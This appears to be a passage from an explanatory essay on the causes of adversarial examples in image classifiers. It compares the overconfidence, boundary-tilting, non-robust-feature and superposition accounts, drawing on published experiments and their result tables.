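The proof depends on how Gal and Smith define an adversarial example. They count only inputs that the model classifies with high confidence. These can be meaningless images far from the data or slightly altered normal images. A picture of a 7 that the model classifies as a 1 with a probability of 0.6 doesn't count. This definition suits a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, though an attacker could still overwhelm that person with them.

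The second condition also assumes most of what one would like to show. It requires confidence to fall immediately outside the balls, including very close to real images, which is a much stronger condition than low confidence far from the data. Gal and Smith point out that theirs is not an "existence" proof, so it doesn't guarantee that any network satisfies the conditions.

They looked for approximations on a dataset of artificial digits whose probability density they could calculate. As an attack progressed, the density of the images fell, even while they still looked like digits. They then tested a network averaged by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate way to sample weights from the posterior:

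| Maximum change | Network | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% |
| 0.1 | HMC average | 14% | 10% |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% |
| 0.2 | HMC average | 32% | 23% |

The attack was barely more effective than noise against the HMC average, whose uncertainty also rose quickly on the altered images. But noise changed the HMC average's labels far more often than it changed the ordinary network's. With MC dropout, Gal and Smith found "holes", regions far from the training data where the uncertainty was wrongly low. An ensemble of dropout networks raised the uncertainty in some of them.

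Two years later, *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) reported similar successes in experiments where two popular gradient attacks failed against Bayesian networks. But in *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) broke Bayesian networks, including some trained with HMC, using fairly unsophisticated attacks. They also identified conceptual and experimental errors in earlier claims of robustness. Gal and Smith's theorem is still valid, but real Bayesian networks evidently don't meet its second condition.

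Abbasi and Gagné (2018) propose this link most directly in *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks*, where they suggest that adversarial examples may arise because classifiers make confident decisions everywhere, including where there are no training data. Without being trained on adversarial examples, their network detected some of them as out-of-distribution and made others harder to produce. They report this only for single-step attacks.

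### Each fault can occur without the other

Adversarial examples lie very close to real images, whereas the extrapolation argument concerns distant points. In the earlier example with a logit gap of 3*x*, confidence becomes extreme because *x* increases from 1 to 5. A change of 0.1 in *x* shifts the log-odds by only 0.3, which is too little to reverse a confident prediction.

Low confidence doesn't make a prediction correct either. If we divide every logit of a CIFAR-10 network by 1,000, the typical gap between the top two logits shrinks from 14.4 to 0.0144, and the confidence falls to about 0.1 for nearly every input that isn't enormously scaled up. But dividing the logits doesn't change their order, so the network still misclassifies every image it misclassified before.

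*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives an example of the reverse case. Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier on artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right equally. It has no adversarial examples, because an attacker can only change its answer by turning the right half grey, and a person would then also be unsure of the class.

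Yet this classifier would be very overconfident on random noise. Suppose it has a logistic output, a weight of 1 for each of the 5,000 pixels on the right, and a constant that puts the boundary at medium grey. If the whole image were noise, the log-odds would typically be about 20 in one direction or the other. The classifier would then have a confidence of 0.999999998 in one class, although the image belongs to neither.

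Pearce and colleagues found that low softmax confidence in trained networks identifies unfamiliar images better than chance. But it identifies attacked images worse than chance, according to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), because the attacks make the network more confident than it is on normal images.

### Boundaries that lie too close to the data

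Tanay and Griffin built their toy problem to challenge the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that many small pixel changes add up to a shift in the classifier's score that grows with the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin replied that the score of a normal image grows at the same rate, so the shift stays the same size relative to the score. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers made errors on 2.7% of normal digits. Fooling them on 99% of digits took changes of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

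This is a fair objection to the idea that more pixels always make a classifier more vulnerable. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with random noise, since a worst-case change still has about √*n* times the effect of a random one. The enlarged digits also contained little new information, because interpolation mostly repeats neighbouring pixels.

They also object that the changes fooling a linear digit classifier are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while those fooling a deep network on photographs look like faint noise. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, add that the linear explanation does not easily explain why many-step attacks work better than single-step ones. If networks were linear near an image, a single step would work as well.

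Tanay and Griffin propose instead that the class boundary is tilted. Real images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting a boundary along a direction of low variance changes few predictions on real images but brings the boundary close to them. In one of their examples, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, but shrinks the distance from the centre of a class to the boundary by a factor of about six.

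This explanation keeps part of Gal and Ghahramani's argument, that the training data don't determine the function where there are no data. But such places can be very close to a real image, in a direction in which real images don't vary. The explanation doesn't depend on great distance from the data or on rising confidence.

In the linear case, Tanay and Griffin measure vulnerability to adversarial examples by the angle between a classifier's weight vector and the line joining the two class means. A classifier that picks the nearest class mean has an angle of zero and is the least vulnerable. The boundary can tilt away from this position when regularization is weak, and stronger regularization reduces the tilt. The Gauss network also picks the nearest class mean, though in feature space, so less tilt may explain its resistance at least as well as lower confidence does. *Bridging Adversarial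 Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt.

### Fragile features that really predict the class

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to features the network learned from its training data, rather than to mistakes about a region without data. The paper calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small, deliberate change to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust, so a network will rely on faint patterns that people don't notice.

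Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Alter the image slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. It still looks like a dog.
3. Label the altered image "cat", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these seemingly mislabelled images and test it on normal ones with correct labels.

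If adversarial changes were meaningless, the new network would learn nothing of use. The table gives its accuracy on normal test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog is labeled "cat", for example, so a network that learned only what a person can see in the training images would give the wrong answer. The network still did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected by chance, so the altered patterns must carry information about the classes.

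Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set produced a considerably robust classifier. Under the same theory, an image that fools one network often fools another because both learn the same fragile features. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the altered images were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

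On this account, the network is confident in an adversarial example because it has learned to respond to patterns in the image that indicated the wrongly predicted class throughout the training data, so its confidence is not extrapolation. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also contrasts this view with theories that blame odd behaviour away from the training data, and argues that some fragile features are entangled with patterns that people recognise.

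Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example arises this way. They cite constructed examples from which a new network learns nothing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

Other recent work suggests that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 numbers. Because of the overlap, each active feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small on normal images, which activate few features at once. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that an attacker can activate combinations of features that never occur in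 natural data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), ordinary networks had about twice as much interference as robust ones. If this is right, adversarial examples are unfamiliar in their combination of features, even though their pixels are close to those of real images.

### Treating one fault at a time

If overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs caused adversarial examples, correcting it should reduce them. Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, provide the best comparison. They trained networks with several methods and adjusted each network's temperature to make their confidences comparable. Two of the methods, Outlier Exposure and ACET, both used a large collection of unrelated pictures in this study, but only ACET searched for altered versions of those pictures that raised the network's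 confidence. RATIO, their own method, combines ACET with adversarial training.

The table gives accuracy on images altered by a change of length 0.5 or less, and mean confidence on unfamiliar images:

| Training | CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10, confidence on unfamiliar images | SVHN, accuracy under attack | SVHN, confidence on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 62.0% | 0.9% | 61.5% |
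| Outlier Exposure | 0.0% | 31.9% | 0.3% | 16.3% |
| ACET | 52.3% | 39.1% | 28.8% | 11.8% |
| Adversarial training | 70.4% | 55.8% | 68.1% | 67.1% |
| RATIO | 70.5% | 33.9% | 64.8% | 11.1% |

Outlier Exposure roughly halved the CIFAR-10 networks' confidence on unfamiliar images and cut the SVHN networks' confidence by almost three quarters, yet attacks still succeeded on practically every image. Adversarial training made the networks far more robust, but they remained confident about unfamiliar images, and the SVHN networks became slightly more confident. It also made the CIFAR-10 networks worse at telling familiar from unfamiliar images, lowering the AUROC from 94.2% to 88.9%.

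ACET is the exception, because it never trains on altered normal images. Lower confidence can't explain its robustness, since Outlier Exposure reached even lower confidence on CIFAR-10 and had no robustness. The two methods differ mainly in ACET's search, which forces the output to stay nearly constant around each unrelated picture. Augustin and colleagues suggest that this teaches the network to ignore spurious features, and that the effect carries over to normal images. ACET used a smaller network than the other methods on CIFAR-10, but the difference in robustness remained on SVHN, where all the networks were of the same kind. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, ACET's robustness nearly vanished, with 6.2% accuracy under attack against 47.7% for adversarial training.

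Small changes to unfamiliar images can restore high confidence in networks trained to be unsure about them, as Meinke and colleagues note. When Augustin and colleagues made such changes to raise the confidence of networks trained with Outlier Exposure, the method's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.5% to 8.7%. Sensitivity to small changes therefore affects both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and it needs its own remedy in both cases.

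*HALO* (2025) also argues, using a toy problem with two classes and two regions of outliers, that adversarial training on the classes alone doesn't protect OOD detection, even where a classifier could in principle be robust both on the classes and in OOD detection. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) attributes this to the lack of samples from outside the classes in such training. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks, some of them adversarially trained, and found that better performance on the training classes isn't in general a reliable sign of better OOD detection.

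The faults aren't completely independent. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) found that adversarially trained networks were much less overconfident than ordinary ones, even on normal images. But that result concerns calibration on familiar data, and the table shows that little of the improvement may extend to unfamiliar images.

### Regions of confidence that pass near every image

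Salvatore and colleagues have revived the link in a different form. For each class, they consider the set of all valid images that a network assigns to that class with confidence above 0.9. If this set spreads through nearly all of image space, it will include many meaningless images and come close to every real image of every other class. Overconfidence and adversarial examples would then have the same cause.

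To sample the set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the confidence exceeds 0.9. They then estimate the number of dimensions in which the samples vary by the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where the λ's are the variances along the samples' principal directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary along a single line, and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in every direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real images of one class it was about 10. In 18 networks, a lower dimension went with higher accuracy under attack and with a greater distance from random noise to the confident region.

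A simplified model shows why the dimension of the confident region could matter. It treats the region as a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the expected squared distance to it from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. But a standard attack, which changes each value in the image by at most 8/255, moves the image a squared distance of at most about 3. The model therefore predicts that the distance shrinks as the dimension rises, but not that it becomes as short as in real attacks.

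The measurements also support the theory less than they seem to. If a network becomes confident after a tiny adjustment, the samples are still almost pure noise, and noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. The participation ratio will then be close to 3,072 whatever shape the confident region has. So a high dimension partly reflects how little the samples had to change, and its correlation with robustness comes partly from the way dimension is measured. A high dimension doesn't imply a large volume either, since even a tiny ball in image space has 3,072 dimensions.

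The samples also bear on a separate question, whether robustness makes a network's confidence sensible. A network with 71% accuracy under attack produced a few recognisable horses, dogs and deer, in the classes where the dimension was lowest. For most other classes, the images it classified with more than 90% confidence still looked like noise.
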